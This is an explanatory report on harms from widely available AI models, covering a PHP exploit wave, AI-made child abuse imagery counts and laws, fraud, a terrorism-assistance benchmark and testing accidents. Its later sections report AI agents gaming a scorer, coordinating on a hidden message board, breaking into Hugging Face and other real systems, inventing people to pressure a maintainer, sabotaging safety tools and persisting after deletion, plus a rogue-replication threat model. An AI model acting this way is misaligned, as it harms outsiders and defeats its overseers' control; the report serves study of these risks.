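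PHP's maintainers planned to release the fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but word of them got out earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known exploitation attempt to 17 October. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that another company's decoy servers recorded a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. These early requests show that defenders had lost part of their head start, though not that anyone had a reliable attack.

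*PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. By the next day there had been millions. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution. One researcher's team built a working attack in less than a day, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen an attack succeed against a real target.

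The attack was hard to use on a large scale because it had to suit each server's software and settings. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said officials had expected attackers to move much faster. By 26 October, one laboratory's decoys had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell.

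GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded about 209,000 attempts on its decoys by the evening of 28 October, and only two successes, both from the same address. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to the number of break-ins. An attacker's success rate on real websites would be different, because many of these attempts were crude and decoys don't represent the servers that companies run.

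A patient attacker did better, starting with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowing them down to 240 suitable targets and breaking into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Dream, which investigated the attacker, counts 25 servers in its own report. The attacker combined PHP2Shell with another flaw and had adapted the attack to that make of firewall. On 22 of the 24 firewalls it only left a way back in, and it concentrated on the two that seemed to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation.

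At the end of October there was still no mass exploitation. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had compromised firewalls but no WordPress sites, although more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

The low number of break-ins doesn't settle that question, because some websites may have escaped when their owners installed the fix or went offline, and others because the attack was difficult. The episode does suggest that access to strong models doesn't quickly turn every serious flaw into a mass attack. The head of threat intelligence at the security company watchTowr described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" for almost a week without publicly producing a reliable,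 general attack. Trail of Bits, another security company, said it had privately built one that worked on several standard set-ups, so the difficulty may not last. Many servers also run old versions of PHP that their owners may never update.

### Whether wide access favours attackers or defenders

Strong AI models could help defenders more than attackers because a software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect every customer. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it argued that defenders will eventually benefit more. It compared strong models to fuzzers, programs that feed unusual input to software to make it fail. Some people once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers became a standard defensive tool. Anthropic expected a dangerous period before defenders gain the advantage, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that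 they will.

Open weights also have advantages for defence. A small security team can keep its code private and use a model that won't refuse legitimate work just because it looks like hacking. De Gregorio adds that AI can spot unusual activity on a network and help contain a break-in, though false alarms can overwhelm the staff who check them.

One argument that AI favors attackers is that they need only one flaw that still works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers can also tolerate more failures than defenders can. If an agent's attack fails on nine servers out of ten, a gang can still make money from the tenth, but a company can't install a fix that breaks one in ten of its systems. Fixes also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI models make that comparison faster.

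Suppose half of the servers that are still vulnerable install a fix each week. If attackers need two weeks to build a working attack, 25 per cent of the servers are still vulnerable when the attack is ready. If AI cuts that time to two days, 82 per cent are still vulnerable. Defenders could bring the share back to 25 per cent only if half of the remaining servers installed the fix every day. A model that finds and writes fixes faster isn't enough by itself, because owners still have to test and install them.

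Wide access is therefore most likely to help defenders where software has active maintainers and updates itself, as web browsers do, and attackers where nobody installs fixes promptly, as with neglected websites and old firewalls. De Gregorio would restrict specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing attacks on critical flaws, and leave the rest of a model open. That would be hard for a model whose weights are public, because hacking and defensive skills overlap.

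When people get access to a model matters as much as how many people get it. A developer that gives a new model to software makers first lets them fix the easiest flaws before attackers have a comparable model. A later release does less harm, because attackers who run the same model will mostly find flaws that defenders have already found. If the weights leak at the start, attackers can begin searching on the same day as defenders and, unlike defenders, don't have to wait for anyone to install a fix.

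## Sexual abuse imagery, fraud and terrorist attack planning

Hackers and weapon-makers gain from each improvement in the best models, but someone who wants to make abuse images, write a convincing scam email or ask for help with an attack may need only a model that has been free to download for years. Police files, court cases and counts of illegal images already document harm from these uses.

### Why abusers run image models themselves

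Most image models start with random noise and remove it step by step until the picture matches a written description. Stable Diffusion, the first good image model that anyone could download, came out in August 2022. It had about a billion weights and ran on a graphics card made for video games, whereas a language model with a trillion weights needs a large server. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of such models as a turning point, because people without technical skill could misuse them too.

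Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit pictures, but the filter was separate software that users could disable. Researchers later found links to child sexual abuse images in the collection of billions of captioned pictures used to train early versions. Removing such images from the training data is not enough, because a model can also combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. Developers could filter more strictly for new models, but the older ones are still in circulation.

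Offenders also fine-tune public models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and share the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 202 such models on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the faces of known victims. The foundation is a British charity with legal permission to search for and assess abuse images.

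According to the foundation, models that run locally remain offenders' "tool of choice". Its analysts have seen offenders warn one another against hosted models because these might keep records that identify their users. Some forums ban members who try to use one. These offenders accept image quality several months behind the best hosted systems in return for privacy.

The criminal hackers described in the last section mostly made the opposite choice. A hacker can present a request as authorised security testing, and much of the work looks like ordinary programming. A request for abuse images can't be disguised in these ways, and the resulting image is itself evidence of a crime.

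Hosted tools also cause some of this harm. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, take no skill to use, and schoolchildren have used them on classmates. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's hosted model Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Not all of those would be illegal. xAI then restricted the feature, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers.

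### The latest counts

The table gives the foundation's counts of realistic AI-made material that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the published count |

The 2026 figure comes from bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), which reports a 40 per cent increase. That increase compares the first six months of 2026 with all of 2025, so the monthly rate was nearly three times that of 2025. It was about 1.8 times that of 2024.

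Still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that people who had been making pictures may have switched to video after several open-source video models came out that year. It adds that the totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The counts therefore show that the material is common and growing, but they don't reliably measure how fast. They also exclude whatever offenders keep on their own machines or exchange through encrypted services.

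AI-made material is still a small share of child sexual abuse material. In 2025 the foundation confirmed 311,610 reports, and 491 of them, about 1 in 630, contained realistic AI imagery. But the foundation put 65 per cent of the AI-made videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

Under-18s in Britain can also use Report Remove to report sexual images of themselves that have spread or might spread. The foundation's analysts assess the images, and the helpline Childline supports the child. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

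Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the argument, made by some people, that wholly synthetic child sexual abuse images harm nobody or might even replace real ones. Many of the images show real children, including survivors whose old abuse images offenders have reworked. Offenders also use fakes to blackmail children who had not been abused before. Realistic fakes waste the time of police searching for children in danger.

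The evidence that viewing such images leads people to abuse children is weaker. The foundation cites a 2021 survey of dark-web users in which 37 per cent of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. The survey covered all abuse material, people chose whether to answer, and some may have wanted contact before they saw any images. It does not support the idea that the images are a safe outlet.

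### The legal response

British law already banned AI-made abuse images, but not the models that offenders had adapted to produce them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool "made or adapted" for creating such images. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison and did not take effect on the day the Act passed.

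Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, police will be able to charge someone over the model alone, without finding any pictures. A website that unknowingly stores such a model avoids liability only if it removes the file promptly once it knows. Ordinary image models remain legal. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models, not at AI developers, and ministers will be able to authorise organisations to hold illegal models for testing.

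European Union negotiators also agreed in June 2026 on an updated directive against child sexual abuse. It covers new technological offences and gives prosecutors longer to bring cases, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Digital Journal's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reports that the directive will cover AI systems that produce abuse material. The change will take time because a directive takes effect through national laws.

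When the foundation reviewed US law in early 2026, no federal law specifically banned such models. Prosecutors could use existing abuse-image laws if an image showed a real child, and obscenity law if it did not. One federal court had ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of wholly synthetic images, though not their production.

These laws can deter people and keep adapted models off mainstream websites, but they can't retrieve copies that people already have. Someone who works offline also leaves little for the police to find.

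### How far the lesson extends to weapons

Abuse imagery is the clearest case of published weights causing harm at scale. It shows that some people will make the effort to run a model themselves if a hosted one might expose them, that users soon remove filters that can be removed, and that a few skilled users can equip many unskilled ones by sharing adapted models.

An image model produces the finished harmful product, while a language model that describes a bomb or pathogen leaves the user to obtain materials and do the practical work. Someone making images can also see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again for free.

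There are also far more people who want abuse images than who plan terrorist attacks. The British government's factsheet cites an estimate of up to 840,000 people in the UK with a sexual interest in children, while the database of American terrorism plots mentioned earlier contains 1,360 cases. If one would-be user in a thousand succeeded in doing harm with a model, 100,000 users would produce about 100 successes, while 100 users would have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing any.

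The spread of abuse imagery is therefore good evidence of how models and adapted copies circulate, but weak evidence of how often people will use them for mass murder. Several years without a successful weapons attack would not be very reassuring either. If only a hundred people try, such a period is likely even when the risk is real, and a single success could kill thousands.

### Fraud losses, phishing and cloned voices

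In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Single cases like this are easy to document, but the total amount of AI-enabled fraud is harder to measure because most victims can't tell whether a criminal used AI.

The FBI's complaint centre first reported AI-related fraud separately in its 2025 figures. It received more than 22,000 such complaints, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported that year. The $893 million leaves out losses where victims didn't notice or report the use of AI. It also includes money that criminals would have stolen anyway with older methods, so it doesn't measure how much AI added to fraud losses.

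In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent them test phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link.

| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (a generic spam message) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, which also researched the recipient online | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and improving the result | 56% |

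The AI did about as well as the experts, but each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Someone who clicks a link also doesn't necessarily lose money. In a 2025 test that Heiding worked on with Reuters, about 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in emails written by several commercial chatbots.

Lower cost probably matters more to fraudsters than better writing. Suppose one in 500 recipients of a personalised scam loses $2,000, so each message brings in $4 on average. A person who earns $20 an hour and spends half an hour on each message costs $10 a message, so the scheme loses money. If a model does the same work for 5 cents, the scheme makes $3.95 a message, and fraudsters can profit from sending tailored scams to people who weren't worth the effort before.

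People already find it hard to tell cloned voices from real ones. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Listeners correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were calm and knew that some of the voices were fake. A parent who hears a clone of their daughter sounding frightened on the phone would probably do worse, though the parent could also ask questions or ring back.

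### Whether fraudsters need local weights

Fraudsters need local weights less than people who make abuse images do. A scam email looks much like an ordinary business email, so a hosted model is unlikely to refuse to write one. In August 2025 Anthropic described a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that offered Claude and other models for romance scams. Fraudsters can also use commercial voice-cloning products. When Consumer Reports examined six companies' products in 2025, four had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

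As with hacking, running a model locally still protects a large fraud operation from a provider that could close its accounts or keep records of its activity. Voice models are also small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so fraudsters could turn to them if providers of hosted voice tools began to check consent properly.

A model is hard to withdraw once its weights are public. In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that generates long, realistic conversations in several voices. It disabled the official page within weeks, after finding that people had used the model in ways it had not intended. Other people had already copied the weights, and copies stayed online. Microsoft did not say whether the misuse included fraud.

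For now, closing every open-weight model would probably reduce fraud only a little, because the hosted alternatives are good and cheap. Bank checks on unusual payments and calling back on a known number help prevent fraud with either kind of model.

### The counter-terrorism benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, published a pilot test of how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 terrorist misuses of AI that the organisation had listed.

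Each test was a single question with no follow-up. The testers' requests stated a harmful purpose, a harmless one such as research, or no purpose. To judge whether an answer gave meaningful help, they compared it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that gave meaningful help | Almost a third |
| Full refusals | 57% |
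| Answers that began with a warning or refusal, then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Requests granted when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Requests granted when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Requests about explosives that models refused | About 80% |
| Requests about avoiding detection, or planning and acting with AI agents, that models granted | About two-thirds |

Changing only the stated reason for a request more than doubled the chance of an answer. Refusals that depend so much on what users say about themselves will stop honest people more reliably than liars. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on explosives or on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what the searches found.

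Open-weight models did not do systematically worse than closed ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude were the safest, and the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax was close behind. But that ranking applies only to models as their developers released them. The pilot also included two models that other people had modified to remove refusals, and these granted 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Falcon3's good score is therefore little guide to what a determined user could get from a modified copy.

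The pilot may understate the risk in some ways and overstate it in others. Persistent users ask again and rephrase, so the models would probably have given more help in real conversations. But nobody tried to use the answers, and the laboratory trial described earlier shows that text can look useful and still fall far short of practical success. Some of the requests that models granted most often, such as those about keeping communications private, closely resemble questions that journalists and dissidents ask. With about 90 answers per model across 26 kinds of misuse, small differences in the ranking mean little.

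### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant. More than 70 people died in these attacks, though AI did not necessarily cause their deaths. Court and police records give more detail on a few cases.

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot "girlfriend" on the app Replika, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it responded with admiration. The chatbot encouraged him but didn't give him any skills he lacked, and he had begun planning before he created it.

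In May 2025 Guy Bartkus died when he blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. An FBI affidavit in the case against his alleged supplier says that Bartkus used an AI chat program to research explosives, and that the supplier sent him large quantities of a chemical ingredient and experimented with him. The chatbot may have shortened his research, but he had human help with the materials and the practical work.

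Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself and blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and guns. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings. Livelsberger had military training, and it isn't clear that he learned anything from ChatGPT that he could not have looked up.

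A model can also help an attacker by supplying simple facts. In April 2025, a shooting at Florida State University killed two people. Chat records from the prosecution show that the accused asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how to operate a gun. A model has little reason to refuse the first question, which is alarming only in the context of the rest of the conversation.

The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) argues that a model without safeguards lets an unskilled attacker imitate a team of experts. None of these four cases fits that description. The chatbots supplied encouragement and quick answers, and the attackers got their weapons and materials elsewhere. But most of these cases involved older models, and an attacker who got more help from a model might also have been better at hiding it.

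The known cases also mostly involve hosted models, so the attackers did not need the weights. If they had run a model on their own computers, no company would have had the chance to notice their conversations and warn the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in Canada over conversations about violence, but did not tell the police because it decided that the conversations did not show an imminent enough threat. The following February the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

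### Propaganda

Extremist groups use AI to produce and translate material faster. By late 2023, Tech Against Terrorism had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-made content from terrorist and violent extremist groups. In 2024, supporters of Islamic State circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Open-weight image and voice models suit this work because hosted services try to block extremist content and may mark their output as AI-made.

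Even old models can write persuasively. In an experiment with 8,221 Americans, published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared real propaganda articles, mostly from covert state campaigns, with articles that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 wrote on the same claims. About 24 per cent of people who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the originals and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. But the participants had agreed to read an article, and persuading them of a political claim is much easier than drawing a stranger into a violent movement. Extremists also have to find an audience, and using a model to write more posts doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them.

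## Accidents when the operator has few safeguards

People who mean no harm can still cause some of the same damage as the criminals and attackers described so far if their model has a fault, training changes it in ways they didn't expect, or an agent goes beyond what they asked. Most of the well-documented accidents happened in 2026 at AI developers and professional evaluators, so drawing conclusions from them about gangs and hobbyists takes some guesswork.

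### Faults that nobody can fix in every copy

Once a model's weights are published or leaked, a fix helps only the operators who install it, and each fine-tuned version may need its own fix.

In August 2024, eight months after researchers reported that Stable Diffusion's training data included links to abuse images, the company Runway removed its official copy of one popular version of the model from Hugging Face. Other people's copies stayed online.

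Nobody can monitor all the copies of an open-weight model. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach and that ran Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so somebody had changed a setting on each of these computers. Almost half offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or connect to other services. No company has a list of the owners, so if one of the models turned out to be dangerous, nobody could warn them all or switch it off. A serious accident caused by a known fault in one of these machines is still a projection.

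### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended that AI rule over people, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said they were bored.

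The table gives results for eight questions that the researchers had selected.

| Model and extra training | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 0% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code | About 20% |
| GPT-4o, secure code | 0% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code that the user had requested for a security class | Almost none |
| GPT-4o, flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase | About 50% with the trigger, under 0.1% without it |
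| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open-weight), flawed code | About 5% |

The version with the security class is the most informative comparison. The code was just as flawed, but the user had openly asked for it, and the model's general behaviour barely changed. So the damage seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant, which in the main experiment was secretly harming the user. The trigger result is worrying for anyone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned, because ordinary testing would miss the problem.

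On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the version of GPT-4o trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) later got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is small enough to run on almost any computer.

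The damage is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the same narrow training damaged answers to some questions much more than others, and that the model's internal activity before the training partly predicted which ones. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly reduced the general damage while teaching the narrow task equally well.

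This can happen without anyone supplying harmful examples. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and a badly designed scoring program may give high marks for cheating. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to cheat this way on programming tasks used in training Claude, after researchers had given it documents describing possible cheats. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on a safety tool, it tried to weaken the tool about 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, which is consistent with the result with the security class.

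An amateur who fine-tunes a model to write malware, or who uses reinforcement learning with a carelessly written scoring program, could therefore also make the model unreliable at unrelated work. They might notice if it gives a bizarre answer one time in five, and OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect. The greater danger is that someone checks only the task they trained for, then connects the model to their email or bank account. The change in behaviour is well established, but there is no well-documented case of serious harm from a model accidentally spoiled this way.

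### The Hugging Face intrusion

A test meant to bring out dangerous abilities can itself do damage, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023. The most serious known example began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a real flaw in popular software into a working attack. The best model in the original study completed 157 of them, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

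In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, mainly a research model that it did not intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed as unintended. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that had no internet access but could install software from a shared internal server.

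OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the shared server |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using messages and reaching the internet |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents makes the server fail |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the server, and agents create a new message board on it |
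| 10 to 12 July | Agents find exposed passwords and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 of the AI agents' records. The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. About 1,200 of them used a message board between 7 and 13 July, and within four hours they had a method for producing the right answer to any task without solving it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

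The agents kept going because some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which explains that the scoring program checks how an agent got its answer as well as whether the answer is correct. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how to fool the scoring program. OpenAI's own version didn't check how agents got their answers, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

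Some agents refused to take part, and at least one hesitated. It wrote that the task didn't permit attacks on a real company, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission and continued. This kind of influence between agents would be hard to catch by testing them one at a time.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses language models to sort security alerts, and that a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend. The attackers had reached some internal datasets and passwords, but the company found no sign that they had altered the public models. Staff then tried to use hosted AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models refused because the records were full of real attack commands. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2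 on its own machines and finished in hours.

At that point Hugging Face didn't know which model was involved, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. It reported the matter to the police as an attack, and to the victim an accident of this kind does look the same as a crime.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. The staff who dealt with the server failure in July did not know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models during training, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

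After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training and began moving risky tests to more isolated machines. It now requires automated monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at this level uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords.

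The outside investigators confirmed the agents' behaviour, but they had little evidence from before or after that week in July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded any assessment of the quality of its safeguards and planned fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those.

### Other tests that reached real people

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises, so the models reached real systems without escaping from anything.

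The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. A newer research model stopped, which suggests progress, but three cases are too few to establish it. When Anthropic later replayed a modified version of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model under test still took offensive actions.

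Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, that the first search missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar accident in late July 2026. Agents attempting a hacking exercise had been given internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were off. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, stopped the tests within an hour and found no resulting harm.

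The exercise was sometimes misconfigured so that it looked impossible to solve within the rules, which may have pushed the agents towards breaking them. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

The table shows how often these tests went wrong. The count for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

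| Test | Number counted | Number that acted against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review of hacking tests | 141,006 runs | 6 (0.004%) |
| AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 (21%) |
| AISI's exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 runs | 1 (3%) |
| OpenAI's agents on the message board | About 1,200 agents | About 700 (58%) |

These percentages don't all estimate the same underlying risk. Most of Anthropic's runs probably had no working route to the internet, while all of AISI's did. OpenAI's 700 agents influenced one another, so they are closer to one large accident than to 700 small ones. The spread suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the model. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded dozens more incidents at the major AI companies, though most did not involve breaking into another organisation.

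### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Agents can also cause trouble outside hacking exercises. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting at data that required a fee or an access code, and evading limits on a web-browsing tool. In one kind of case, models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins.

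Even a small model can cause an accident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

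Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company is changing its training to reduce this and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has also built a filter that blocks a model's action if the model seems to be trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). A hobbyist could easily give a downloaded model a task like Haiku's, but would have neither the filter nor a team to search the records afterwards.

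### Agents that copy themselves or keep running

A more extreme possibility is that agents spread beyond anyone's control. METR described this threat model, which it called rogue replication, in November 2024. The agents would start from weights that had been stolen or published, or that a model had copied out of its developer's computers. They would earn money, legally or by fraud, rent computers to run more copies, and hide well enough that the authorities couldn't shut them all down. METR estimated that agents that captured 5 per cent of the money lost to one common kind of business email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to rogue replication, but it based this on reasoning about future models, not on an experiment.

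A population of AI copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before someone shuts it down. At an average of 1.1, 100 copies grow to about 260 after ten rounds of copying. At 0.9, they shrink to about 35. Defenders can therefore shrink the population without finding every copy, as long as they find enough to keep the average below 1.

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests the skills an AI agent would need to replicate by itself: getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. It could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks and with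 setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that current models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

In December 2025 AISI reported that the best models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent. This doesn't mean that a model had a 60 per cent chance of replicating. An agent that had to complete four steps in a row, with a 60 per cent chance at each, would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. Real companies would also check identities and investigate complaints.

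Open weights make one of these steps unnecessary, since an agent can download its own weights instead of stealing them. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University told two open-weight models to make working copies of themselves. Each model ran on a computer that already held its weights. Meta's Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 9. But starting a second copy on a machine prepared for it is much easier than finding, paying for and keeping a machine elsewhere.

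Cost would also limit this. By the earlier estimates, a server for a model with a trillion weights costs $960 a day. An agent using the server alone would have to earn that much to keep running, while 80 agents sharing it would each have to earn only $12 a day. Small models can run on ordinary computers at very little cost, but they are the least likely to manage the rest.

No model is known to have copied its own weights to survive in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic states that Claude did not do so in the three break-ins it reported in July. But the incidents show that a group of agents can continue its work after the operator has deleted it. OpenAI erased the agents' message board in early July without knowing what it was, and agents had built another by the day the server was back. One agent handed its work to a second agent that had a larger budget for the same task. In AISI's exercise,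 an agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Agents have therefore already kept working while their operator lost track of them, but agents that fund themselves and survive outside their operator's systems are still a projection.

### From laboratories to gangs and hobbyists

The developers' accidents happened partly because they deliberately took some of the most capable models in existence, turned off safeguards, gave them hacking tasks that might be impossible and let them work for a long time. Few hobbyists do anything like this. Anthropic thinks the behaviour its models showed in the break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack.

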